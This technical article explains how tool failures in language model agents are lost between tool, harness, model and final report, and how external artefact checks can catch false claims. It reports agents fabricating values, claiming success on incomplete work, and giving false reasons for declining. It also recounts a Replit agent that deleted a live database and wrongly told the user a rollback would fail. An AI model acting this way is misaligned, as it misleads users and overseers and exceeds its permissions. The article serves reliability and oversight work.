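# Showing tool errors and checking results from outside in language model agents

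## How a tool failure reaches the transcript or is lost on the way

A language model agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it gives a final answer. The tools are ordinary programs that search a database, run a command or write a file, and they can fail, for example when a server takes too long to answer or an account lacks permission to open a folder. The person who set the task rarely watches the calls. They receive a final message and often a file, and either can look complete even though a tool failed.

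The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back, how the system recovers from failures and when the run may stop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its coding product Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Bolin (2026), however, uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* when he describes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The distinction between harness and model matters for tool failures because the harness handles every failure before the model can read about it.

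### The agent loop

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to compile a report from 12 documents on a company server and save it as report.html. The agent has one tool for reading a document and another for writing a file.

The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the two tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. According to Bolin, the model then either writes a final response or requests a tool call. A request is a structured message. In the format specified by Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it contains an identifier, the name of a tool and the input for that tool, which here is a document number. The harness runs the tool and produces a tool result with the same identifier. It appends the request and result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model now has document 1 in its prompt and requests document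 2.

The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a tool call, regardless of what the message says. Bolin treats this message as the end of the turn, when the work is complete from the agent's side and control returns to the user. Bolin also points out that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it has written to disk. The basic loop has no step that compares the message with that code.

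In the invented run, documents 1 to 6 arrive in order. The request for document 7 times out. Document 8 arrives, but the server refuses the request for document 9 because the agent's account lacks permission to read it. Documents 10 to 12 arrive. The agent has read only ten documents, but it writes the file and ends with the message "All 12 sources reviewed, report written to report.html."

The harness had a way to report both failures. A tool result in Anthropic's format has a content field for text and a flag, `is_error`, which the code that runs the tool can set to true. In Anthropic's example, a weather tool cannot reach its service, so the code returns the connection error with the flag set. Anthropic expects the model to tell the user that it could not get the weather, and why. But both fields are optional, so a result with only an identifier is valid. If the code returns such a result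 after a tool fails, the model receives the same thing it would from a tool that worked and had nothing to return.

Many tools reach the harness through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes a tool error, which the model reads, from a protocol error, which goes to the host application's code and not to the model. When a tool's code throws an exception (a programming language's signal that something went wrong), the protocol's toolkit converts it into a tool error with the exception's message as the text. The model receives only that text, so "No permission to read document 9" is more useful than "Error". Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* later changed malformed inputs to be reported as tool errors, so that the model can read what was wrong and correct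 its call.

### Three copies of the record

The transcript is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. A run produces more than one version of it, and a failure can appear in one and be missing from another.

The model reads a working copy, which grows with every call. Harnesses trim this copy because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional service that removes the oldest tool results and leaves a placeholder for each. By default it starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and keeps the three most recent results. Suppose the invented run makes one call per document and passes that threshold after document 12. The service keeps the results for documents 10, 11 and 12 and removes both error messages. Unless the agent mentioned the failures when they happened or saved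 a note about them, it now writes its report from a transcript that shows the same placeholder for documents it read and documents it never received.

Compaction is more drastic because it replaces the whole history with a summary written by a model. By default, Anthropic instructs the model to include the errors encountered and how the agent resolved them. But the sample summary in the same documentation gives the reading done so far only as a count of 52 files. If the reading in the invented run were summarized the same way, as "read 12 documents", both failures would be lost, and the agent would continue as if the summary were the original history.

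The log that engineers read can contain more than the model's copy, since under Anthropic's context editing the client application keeps the unmodified history. It can also contain much less. The record of a single tool execution is covered by *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a document still in development from OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring data. The record includes an error type only if the operation ended in an error. The tool's arguments and result are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. If the request for document 7 returns an empty text and no exception, a log with these defaults shows a tool call without an error and lacks the empty text an engineer could use to work out what happened.

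In the example, the user sees only the closing message and report.html, and must rely on them for any information about documents 7 and 9.

### Four places where a failure can vanish

*Silent failure* is a common name for a tool failure that nobody downstream can see. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats it as a property of the whole chain of agent, wrapper, interface and tool, so the tool alone is not always the cause. Each of the two failures in the invented run can be lost at any of four points on the way to the user.

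The first place a failure can be lost is the wrapper, the code that connects a tool to the harness. A programmer who does not want one bad document to crash the run may have the wrapper catch the timeout on document 7 and return empty text, so the document appears to be blank. The wrapper may treat the refusal of document 9 the same way, or return the refusal notice as though it were the document.

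*Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis*, a bug report from the software hosting company GitLab, describes an agent that tried to create a merge request, which is a proposal to add a change to a project's code. The server answered with HTTP 403, the web's standard code for refused access. The tool's own code caught the exception and returned the error message as ordinary text. The harness also searched returned text for five phrases typical of errors, but this message matched none of them. The engineer's event log and the user's interface therefore both showed a success, and the flow moved on to its next step although no merge request existed. The error text was still in the tool's response, where a model could have read it. GitLab names four more tools with the same pattern.

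The harness may later repair or replace a result without leaving a trace. Retrying is standard advice. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends retries that handle passing errors "transparently" and fallbacks to alternative tools. A hidden retry that succeeds does the user no harm, since the right document arrives, but a hidden fallback can supply the wrong one. After three timeouts, the harness might serve last year's version of document 7 from a cache, and for document 9 it might fetch the public abstract. It returns both as successes, and the model can hardly tell that they are substitutes unless the harness labels them. The harness can also lose errors by shortening output. If it fetches the documents as a batch and cuts the output at a fixed length, it removes a list of errors at the end.

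A harness can also lose a failure because its programmer misunderstood the protocol. In the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, a failed tool call returns a normal result with the error flag set, so code that only catches exceptions will miss it. The protocol's guidance is to check the flag. If the harness instead fetches document 9 as a "resource", a kind of data that the host application reads itself, the refusal arrives as a protocol error. That error reaches the model only if the application's programmer has written code to pass it on.

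Even if both error messages reach the transcript in full, the model can still ignore them. It is reasonable for the model to go on to document 8 after a timeout, and the failure is lost only if nothing later in the run accounts for the gap. For example, the model may plan its report as though it had 12 sources, or fill in the content of document 9 from a passing mention in document 10. Anthropic's documentation describes what Claude will do with an error, but no step in the loop makes a model do it.

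A failure can also be lost at the last step, the final report. The agent may write "Document 7 timed out, continuing with document 8" midway through the run and still report 12 sources in its closing message. It can omit the failure from the message, from report.html or from both, and a colleague who receives only the file won't see a failure mentioned only in the message. Developers can test for this separately. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes a *Failure Communication Evaluator*, which uses a language model to grade how an agent informs its user about tool failures, on five levels from "Failure" to "Excellent".

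### Terms for failures and for reports about them

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by whether the tool's response reports them, and sorts the agent's answers by how they handle the missing value. The terms below follow that division and add "false success" for claims about the task as a whole. The lines all come from the invented run or variants of it.

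| Term | Meaning | Line from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled failure | The tool result itself reports the failure. | Result for document 7: "Error: request timed out." |
| Unsignalled failure | The result carries a success status, but its content is unusable or incomplete. | Result for document 9: "Status: ok. Text: [REDACTED]." |
| Fabrication | The agent states as fact a value that the tools did not return or could not support. | "Document 7 puts the repair costs at 4.2 million euros." |
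| Honest failure report | The final answer gives what the agent could not obtain, and the true reason. | "I read 10 of 12 documents. Document 7 timed out, and I lack permission for document 9." |
| False success | The agent claims that the task is complete when the state of the files, database or service shows that it is not. | "All 12 sources reviewed, report written to report.html." |

The same permission refusal can produce a signalled or an unsignalled failure. The failure is signalled if the server's refusal reaches the model as an error, and unsignalled if the tool returns a success status with blacked-out text.

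Sethi and colleagues count a response as fabrication not only when a model invents content, but also when it repeats corrupted content as the answer or reads missing data as zero or "none". An agent that receives an empty text for document 7 and writes "Document 7 reports no incidents" has therefore fabricated, even though it made up no figure. If an agent passes on a doubtful value with a warning, they count that separately as a hedged response.

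An honest report must include the true reason for a failure, because an agent can withhold a value and still mislead. An agent that says "I am not able to open documents of this type" discloses that document 7 is missing but gives a false reason, since the tool opens such documents and the cause was a timeout. Sethi and colleagues call this an unfaithful refusal. It would send the user looking for another file format when a second attempt might have been enough.

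### Who should catch the failure

There are four competing views on how to handle tool failures. The first is that the harness should tell the agent about every failure in plain words, since the agent chose the call and can retry it, work around it or inform the user. The second favours artefact checks, in which ordinary code tests what the agent delivers, such as whether report.html exists, parses and lists 12 sources. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) similarly argues that a harness should compare the agent's claims with the real state of the system. The third is that a second model should read the run, because it might notice a paragraph about document 7 when the agent never obtained that document. The fourth is that a check has to be out of the agent's reach and separate from its objective, meaning whatever its training, instructions or selection push it to achieve. Otherwise, the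 agent may come to produce 12 entries in a source list because the check counts entries.

A system can combine all four, and the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on, which depends on three questions. The first is whether agents notice a failure that carries no error message. If document 9 arrives as a blank page with a success status, the harness has no error to pass on, and the failure is caught only if the model notices it. The second is whether the harness should warn the agent about a result that fails a check or withhold the result, removing it before the agent or the user can rely on it. The third is what a passed check establishes. The file report.html can exist, parse and list 12 sources even though it is based on only ten documents.

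## The view that every failure should be reported to the agent

An agent can retry a failed tool call, look for the same information elsewhere or tell the user what is missing only if it receives a report of the failure. If the request for document 7 times out and the model receives an empty text, it has no reason to request the document again, even though a second request might have worked.

Checks at the end of a run come too late for the quickest repairs. A program that inspects report.html, or a second model that reads the run, may find that nothing in the report comes from document 7, but someone then has to restart the work, when the agent could have repeated the request within seconds. The agent also has information that the tool's programmer lacked. The programmer can't predict whether document 7 will be central to a report or will repeat what document 6 covers, but the model has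 the user's request and the other documents in its prompt. Reporting the error also takes little extra code, because the tool has often caught it already and only has to pass it on.

### Fabrication with and without an error message

Sethi and colleagues provide direct evidence for this view. They wrote 1,024 test questions about 16 fictional internal systems, including banking, staff records and flights. Each question asks for an exact value, such as the balance of one account, that the model can get from only one tool. The tool always fails, in one of eight ways. Two are signalled failures, a server error and a timeout, which return "status: error". The other six return "status: ok" with nothing usable.

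The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. It had to call the tool on its first turn, could call it again on the next two, and then had to answer. Every call returned the same broken result, so the experiment measures whether the model reports that information is missing, rather than how well it retries or finds another source. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the answers. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it is fabricated or gives a false reason for declining.

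The main results cover 688 of the 1,024 questions. The other 336 ask for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so the answer "this tool does not provide that" is true. The judge often marked such answers as false excuses. A person reviewed ten of these verdicts and upheld none of them.

With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value returned by the tool, 14.10% of the 688 answers were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure, with 86 questions for each type:

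| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Response without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

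The average for the six unsignalled types is 18.8%, so the 45.3% for redacted values is an extreme case. Across the study's 5,111 responses, the judge found only one that passed on a doubtful value and warned that it might be unreliable.

The gap between 0.0% and 45.3% overstates what an error status alone can do. The two signalled failures contain nothing that looks like an answer, while a redacted or corrupted response has something where the answer should be. The experiment has no redacted value with "status: error", so it can't separate the effect of the status from that of the content. The fairest comparison is between a timeout and an empty result, since neither contains a value, and they differ by about 8 percentage points. For future work, Sethi and colleagues suggest testing this directly by converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model reads them.

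The wording of the prompt mattered less than the type of failure, but the problem persisted under every prompt that lacked a specific defence. With a neutral prompt that gave no instruction about tool output, 10.17% of answers were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. The rates of dishonest answers were 24.67% for CrewAI, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 12.06% for smolagents, but the first two come from a simpler test that replayed a single turn, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. They audited the standard prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

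### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues then added the missing instruction, which told the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. On the same 688 questions, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The instruction improved 92 answers and made one worse.

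Two other instructions asked the model to verify the tool's output but gave it no named way to declare failure. They reduced the rate to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the most effective instruction also lists empty results, nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text as failures. These closely match the failures in the benchmark, so the list may account for some of the improvement.

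The line also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. On the eight systems that were not used to choose the instruction, it reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

The harness can also find the line with a simple text search. Over 99.6% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports, while almost half of the answers without the line contained fabrications. A harness could therefore hold back any answer that lacks the line. This would not catch every false explanation, because Sethi and colleagues found some answers that gave the right status followed by a false reason.

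These results have substantial limits. The benchmark contains only failed calls, so it can't measure how often the line would make a model reject good data. The tools were simple stand-ins with fixed responses. The judge comes from the same family as the main model, and one person annotated a sample of 30 answers to check its labels. Agreement on the questions within the tools' scope was 94.4%.

There is less evidence from other models. Sethi and colleagues tested three of the prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Compared with the neutral prompt, the prompt that told the model to rely on the tool raised fabrication by 17.49, 6.24 and 15.33 percentage points respectively. An instruction to verify the output lowered it in all three models, significantly in two. Fabrication was more common in the smaller models. They did not test the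 status line on these models, so the evidence for its effect comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. None of the four models is at the current frontier.

### How current interfaces mark a failed call

In the Model Context Protocol, the tool errors that a model reads are ordinary results with the field `isError` set to true and an explanation in the content. They cover failed calls to outside services, invalid inputs and broken business rules, according to *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification dated 28 July 2026. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date in the past and includes today's date in the message, so the model can choose a valid date.

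A protocol error replaces the result with a numeric code and a message, such as −32602 and "Unknown tool". Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. Client applications should pass tool errors to the model, but passing on protocol errors is optional, on the grounds that a model is less likely to recover from them. Likelihood of recovery is a reasonable test of what helps with a retry, but the user also needs to know what failed. A model that can't fix a server error can still tell the user that it never received document 9.

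The harness has to put a result in the transcript even when a tool call fails. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* instructs developers to return one result for every tool call, and a request with a missing result produces an error. If a protocol error leaves the harness without a result, the harness's programmer has to write one. An empty result would keep the run going but hide the failure from the agent.

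The main model providers differ in how they mark failures. Anthropic uses an optional `is_error` flag. For Amazon's Nova models, AWS's *Reporting an error* recommends returning a result even after a failure, with the status set to "error" and the exception's message as the content. For Google's Gemini models, Google Cloud reserves an `error` key for error details. If the developer uses neither that key nor the matching `output` key, the entire response counts as output. Google also documents another Gemini interface, which has an optional `isError` field.

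OpenAI's *Function calling* lets the developer choose the format of a function's output, which is typically a string that can contain data, an error code or plain text. An October 2025 version of OpenAI's Java library gives these outputs a status, but *Class ResponseInputItem.FunctionCallOutput* lists only `in_progress`, `completed` and `incomplete` as values, so developers have to state an ordinary function's failure in the text. The same library's *Class ResponseOutputItem.McpCall*, which records calls to Model Context Protocol servers, has both an error field and a `failed` status.

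Stating a failure in text the model can read is sensible with any provider. The "status: error" in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues was part of the data the tool returned, so their results support this practice. The experiment did not test any provider's error flag.

### What an error result should contain

A flag indicates only that something went wrong. A good error result also includes enough detail for the model to choose between retrying, using another source and reporting that the information is missing. None of the interfaces above prescribes these details, so the tool's programmer has to supply them.

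The status needs more values than "ok" and "failed". A tool that retrieves half of a list should return "partial", and a write with an unclear outcome should return "unknown". The failure class should come from a short fixed set, such as timeout, permission denied, rate limit or invalid input, so that the harness can act on it without searching the message for phrases that indicate failure. GitLab's harness searched for such phrases and missed the refused merge request.

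The result should state whether a retry can help, and when. Anthropic recommends a message such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." rather than just "failed". Including what the tool attempted, its arguments and the number of tries stops the model from repeating a call that the harness has already tried several times. For any call that changes data, the result should state whether the change may already have taken effect. It should also show how complete the data are by giving the number of rows returned, the number available and whether the output was cut short.

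The table shows how this works for the two failed documents. The bad version is the same for both.

| Field | Bad version, document 7 or 9 | Good version, document 7 | Good version, document 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | ok | failed | failed |
| Failure class | none | timeout | permission denied |
| Can a retry help? | not stated | yes, after 60 seconds | no, unless access changes |
| Attempted | not stated | read document 7, three tries of 30 seconds | read document 9, one try |
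| Effect of a write | not stated | none, the call only reads | none, the call only reads |
| Completeness | not stated | 0 of 1 documents, nothing cut | 0 of 1 documents, nothing cut |
| Text | "" | "Document 7 not received. The server did not respond in time." | "Document 9 not received. The account report-agent lacks read permission. The records team can grant it." |

The model can't distinguish the two failures from each other or from a blank document in the bad version. The good version lets it retry document 7 after a minute and tell the user whom to ask about document 9.

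Good error messages state facts without giving orders. Anthropic suggests including what Claude should try next, but it also trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted, because an outsider may have planted them. Claude may refuse to follow such an instruction or ask the user to confirm it. "A retry may succeed after 60 seconds" is as helpful as "Call this tool again in 60 seconds" and less likely to look like an attack.

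### Timeouts on writes

Document 7 is a simple case because reading a document twice does no harm. Suppose the agent also has a tool that publishes the finished report on the company's website, and a call to it times out after 30 seconds. The timeout shows only that the client stopped waiting. The request may never have arrived, the server may have published the report but failed to deliver its reply, or the server may still be working. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a request timeout raised inside a client or server toolkit as an example of a purely local error in its list of error codes.

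When a tool tries to publish a report and gets no confirmation within 30 seconds, it should return the status "unknown", with a message such as "No confirmation within 30 seconds. The report may already be online." If the status were "failed", the agent might publish the report a second time. Repeating a payment or an email to customers would be a worse mistake.

The agent can find out with a read-back, which means checking the server's current state before trying again. Here it would request the list of published reports. If the report is listed, the job is done. If it isn't, the server may still be processing the first request, so the agent should wait and check again before retrying.

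An idempotency key, a unique identifier that the client sends with the write, avoids this uncertainty. If the server receives the same key twice, it performs the write once and returns the original outcome. The server has to support such keys, and the harness has to reuse the first attempt's key when it retries. If the harness generates a new key, the server will treat the retry as a new request.

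The Model Context Protocol lets a server label its tools with `idempotentHint`, which indicates whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A harness could use the label to decide which calls to retry automatically. But Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that such labels may be inaccurate and that clients should never base decisions about tool use on labels from an untrusted server. For a write without a reliable label or a key, it is safer to tell the agent that the outcome is unknown.

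### Permission denials

A retry won't open document 9, and the agent should not look for another way in. Somebody decided that this account may not read the document, and the agent has no authority to overrule them. If the error is only "could not open document", the agent could easily miss this and might search for a cached copy or use another tool with wider permissions to finish its task.

A clear denial message includes the account, the missing permission and the person or team who can grant it. The agent can pass this on to the user, who can then request access or decide to do the report without document 9. The message should not suggest other paths or accounts. If even the document's existence is confidential, the server can give a general contact, such as the help desk, instead of the document's owner.

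Some refusals never produce an error. The Model Context Protocol lets a server adjust its list of tools to the permissions of the account requesting it, so an agent without access to the personnel system may not see the personnel tool. The agent then has no denial to report and may tell the user that no such data source exists. If the harness detects that permissions have shortened the list, it can add a sentence about this to the prompt.

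In other cases the server only needs input from the user. The Model Context Protocol has a separate result type for this, `input_required`, which contains a question such as a request for a username. The client asks the user and repeats the call with the answer, so the agent doesn't have to treat a missing detail as a refusal.

### Empty results and failed searches

An empty list can mean that the tool searched everything and found no matches, or that the search never ran. If an agent searches the company server for safety incidents and receives an empty list because the search index is offline, it may tell the user "There were no incidents this year," and the user has no reason to doubt it.

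A search tool should therefore treat a search with no matches as a success and report what it searched, for example "0 matches in 4,210 documents, all 3 archives searched". If one archive did not respond, the status should be "partial" and the message should identify that archive. If no search took place, the status should be "failed". Anthropic's web search tool has separate error codes for different failures, including too many requests, an overlong query and an internal error, so none of these needs to look like a search with no matches.

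Looking up a specific record is different, because the record is expected to exist. In an example from the Model Context Protocol, an agent requests a note with the identifier "drafts", which does not exist. The tool returns an error and lists the identifiers that do exist, so the agent can correct its request.

The status line tested by Sethi and colleagues does not distinguish a failed query from one that correctly finds nothing. Their instruction requires the model to write FAILED after an empty result, even when the message is "Query executed, no rows returned". This is reasonable in their benchmark, because every question is about a value that should exist. In an open search, the same instruction would make the model report a failure when the true answer is that there were no matches. A third option such as `retrieval_status: NO_MATCHES` would fix this, but only if the tool reports whether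 the query failed or found no matches.

### Retries, fallbacks and shortened output

When a brief network fault interrupts a read, the harness can retry it without involving the model and return the document when it arrives. The result should still include the number of attempts, as in "received on attempt 3". A model with 20 more documents to fetch can then allow for delays, and an engineer can see that the server is failing intermittently before it stops responding.

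Retries also need a limit that covers both the harness and the model. According to Anthropic, Claude retries an invalid tool request two or three times before it apologizes to the user. If the harness tries each of the model's three requests three times, the server receives nine requests. A field with the number of attempts so far lets the harness and the model stop earlier.

A fallback needs a more prominent label because it changes what the agent has read. If the harness replaces document 7 with last year's version, the result should have the status "partial" and begin with something like "Cached version from March 2025. Current version unavailable." The agent can then decide whether the old version is good enough and mention its date in the report.

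When a harness shortens a long output, it should give the original length and explain how to get the rest, as in "rows 1 to 200 of 1,340, next page available". This note belongs at the top, where a later cut is less likely to remove it. Similarly, when a harness clears old results from the prompt to save space, it can replace each one with a short line such as "document 7: failed, timeout" instead of using the same placeholder for all of them, so the agent can still see the failure when it writes its final answer.

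### Long errors and secrets

The main objection to reporting every failure is that raw errors are poorly suited to a model. A crashed program may produce hundreds of lines listing the functions that were running, and only a line or two may help the agent decide what to do. The rest take up space it needs for its task. Errors can also reveal secrets. A database error may include the server's address and a password, which an agent could copy into a report or send to another tool.

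The risk is greater because passing on raw errors is the easy option. The exception handling in the Model Context Protocol's toolkit sends the model whatever error text the database library produces, unless the programmer catches the exception and explicitly returns an error result with different text.

But the objection concerns the raw text of an error, which the agent doesn't need in order to know that a call failed. The harness can give the model the short fields described above and keep the full error in a log for engineers, with the two linked by a reference number. In Strands Agents' *ToolResultBlockData*, for example, a tool result has a status and content for the model, and a separate field keeps the original error object for error handlers and other code. The Model Context Protocol similarly requires servers to sanitize tool output and recommends that clients log tool use for audits.

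Replacing every error with "An error occurred" protects the password but leaves the model unable to distinguish a timeout from a refusal. The tool should assign the failure class before sanitizing the error, then build the model's message from a fixed template for that class. An unfamiliar error gets the class "other" and a reference number, so the message at least shows that the agent has no document.

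### Failures that the tool's code does not recognize

A tool can only report failures that its own code detects. In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, the high rates all come from results that the tool labelled as successes, and better error messages don't help when a tool produces no error.

A harness can turn some of these into signalled failures by checking the result before the model reads it. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare an output schema, a formal description of the fields and types in its results, and recommends that clients validate results against it. If the schema requires a numeric account balance, "[REDACTED]", "#Zx!!", a null and a missing field will all fail validation. The harness can then return an error that names the faulty field.

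The test is only as strict as the schema. Flight status is usually text, and so is "[REDACTED]", so the schema has to list the permitted values to exclude it. A balance that is outdated, or plausible but wrong, is still a number and passes. The model then has to notice the error before the answer reaches the user.

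## The view that ordinary code should check files, builds and system state

When an agent writes "report written to report.html", a short program can check whether the file exists. Many other closing claims are just as easy to test, such as that a project builds, that the tests pass or that a merge request is open. An artefact check compares such a claim with the file, build or service it refers to. It works whether or not the tool failure produced an error message. In the GitLab case, a query for the new merge request would have found nothing, even though the log showed a success.

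These checks also take little compute. Testing a file takes milliseconds, and even a full build doesn't need a model. The same file gets the same result every time, so an engineer can rerun a check and see why it failed.

The agent's closing message can't replace these checks, because the model writes it from its transcript and can't see the files directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) relays a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an earlier attempt at a task. The work looked almost done because the task list was nearly finished and the project folder had no unsaved edits, but the first attempt had changed nothing. The second agent ticked off the remaining steps, also changed nothing, and declared the task complete. This is an anecdote, but a simple comparison of the project before and after the run would have shown that nothing had changed.

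Jarmak also cites 1,750 runs with four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external test. Users currently do much of this checking by hand. Tang and colleagues (2026), whose study Jarmak summarizes, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that when agent misbehaviour was visibly resolved, the user had to correct it explicitly in 91.49% of cases. The study doesn't include false claims that nobody noticed.

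### Checks on a single file

The weakest check is whether the file exists. It catches an agent that never called the write tool or that saved the report in the wrong folder. But it still passes if the file is empty or left over from last week.

A size check catches empty files. Programs often create a file before writing to it, so a crash between the two steps leaves a file of zero bytes. A minimum of 2,000 bytes would also catch a report that contains only a heading, but not a saved error page, which can easily be longer.

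The harness can check whether a file comes from this run by comparing its last modification time with the run's start time. This fails if the agent copies last week's report, because the copy usually gets a new timestamp. Giving each run an empty output folder ensures that no old file is already there, though the agent could still copy one in. If the task is to edit an existing file, the harness should save the original and compare the two versions afterwards.

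The next check is whether the file parses, meaning that a program can read it by the rules of its format. A JSON file that breaks off halfway fails this check because its closing bracket is missing. But browsers and most HTML parsers silently repair missing tags, so half an HTML report can parse without an error. The harness therefore needs its own rules for report.html, such as requiring a title and a source list with a number for each document. A file that passes has the required form, but its paragraph about document 9 could still be invented.

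### Links, references and packages

A well-formed report can cite pages that don't exist. A script can extract every link and request it, and a "not found" reply identifies a dead or invented address. A success code is weaker evidence, because some sites also return it with their error pages, and a real page may be unrelated to the claim it is cited for.

The script can check an academic reference by looking up the paper's permanent identifier and comparing the title, authors and year, since a model may attach a real identifier to a paper it has made up. When Jarmak audited her own research pipeline, she found a generated reference list with fabricated, mis-cited and untraceable sources. She could not trace the central figure behind its thesis to any source and had to relabel it as an untested hypothesis. A lookup would have exposed the fabricated entries, but someone has to compare the source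 with the claim to catch the mis-cited ones.

Invented names are more dangerous in code. Programs rely on packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and an attacker who guesses which names models invent can upload malware under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

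Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invent package names. He collected 199,840 answers to programming prompts and extracted the packages they mentioned. The share of mentions that referred to a non-existent package ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. All five models had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of these differ by a single edit from a registered package, so a person skimming the code could easily miss them.

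The models answered from memory, and Churilov did not test agents that can search the registry, which might do better. On the other hand, his prompts had been public since January 2025, and the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

His procedure is also a good template for a package check. He queried each registry in two ways and recorded "exists", "absent" or, after a timeout or server error, "unknown". He counted a name as absent only if both methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A harness can't wait that long, but it should keep the "unknown" verdict. Without it, the harness would treat every real package as invented whenever the registry was briefly offline.

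The check also has to distinguish package names from import names. For example, Python code that uses the package PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct import lines of this kind as inventions, and 26 of the names he listed as shared by all five models were such cases. A check on import lines therefore needs a table that maps import names to packages. For install commands, it should use the exact name, because the package manager will fetch the package with that name.

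Even a correct existence check misses many bad names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examines small coding models that run on a user's own computer.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, so a check for whether the package exists would pass them. Churilov's rates leave out such cases because he counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

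Whether a name belongs to a real package can also change over time. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov classified as invented, 25 were real packages about six months later, and at least one of those had carried malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A stricter check looks up each package in a database of known malicious packages, as Churilov did, or accepts only packages that the project's owners have approved.

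### Builds and tests

A build turns source code into a program that can run, and it fails if the code refers to a missing file or function. But on the agent's own machine, a build may succeed only because of a package that the agent installed by hand or a file that it never added to the project. A clean checkout, which is a fresh copy of the project from version control in an empty folder, contains neither.

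A successful build from a clean checkout shows that the saved files and declared packages are complete enough to compile, but not that the program does what the user asked. A build proves less in a language such as Python, where many errors appear only when the faulty line runs.

Running the tests goes further because it executes the code and compares its behaviour with what whoever wrote them expected. A test program returns an exit code, a number that is zero for success. The harness should run the tests itself and read that number, since the agent's summary of the output is a claim that would also need checking.

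The exit code can still be misleading. If a script pipes the test output through a second program to shorten it, the shell by default returns the second program's exit code, so a failed test run looks like a success. Go's test command also exits with success for a package that has no tests. The harness should therefore also check that the expected number of tests ran, although flawed tests can still pass on unfinished work.

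### Reading a record back from the service

If an agent claims to have done something that leaves no file to inspect, such as publishing a report or changing a customer's address, the harness can request the record from the service and compare it with the intended change. The previous section recommended this check after a timeout, but it is just as useful after an apparent success.

The comparison should cover the content, since a published report with the right title may still be last month's version. The harness should also allow for delays, because some services take a few seconds to show a new record. The read-back should bypass any cache on the agent's side, which might return the value the agent tried to write instead of the one the service stored.

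Jarmak applies the same principle to several kinds of work. The evidence should come from the system that holds the state being checked, not from a second paraphrase of the agent's report.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent changed the code. | The difference between the first and last versions, and tests run in the recorded workspace |
| The agent changed the structure of a database. | The file that defines the change, the resulting structure, and a test on an isolated database |
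| The agent changed a cloud setting. | The difference in the configuration, and the setting as the cloud service now returns it |
| The report reflects certain records. | The records themselves, and the steps that turned them into the report |

A read-back can confirm that the service stored a report word for word, but not that anything in the report is true, so the other checks are still needed.

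An agent's claim that something is impossible also needs testing. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing it. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself. "The rollback did work," he wrote in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. A false report of failure can do as much damage as a false report of success, because a user who believes it may give up on data that still exist. The appropriate check is to attempt the restore, preferably into a separate copy.

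### Required outputs for the 12-document report

To apply these checks to the invented run, somebody first has to write down what the agent must deliver. For the report on 12 documents, the list could be:

- a file report.html in the run's output folder, modified after the run started and at least 2,000 bytes long
- a source list in that file with one entry for each document from 1 to 12
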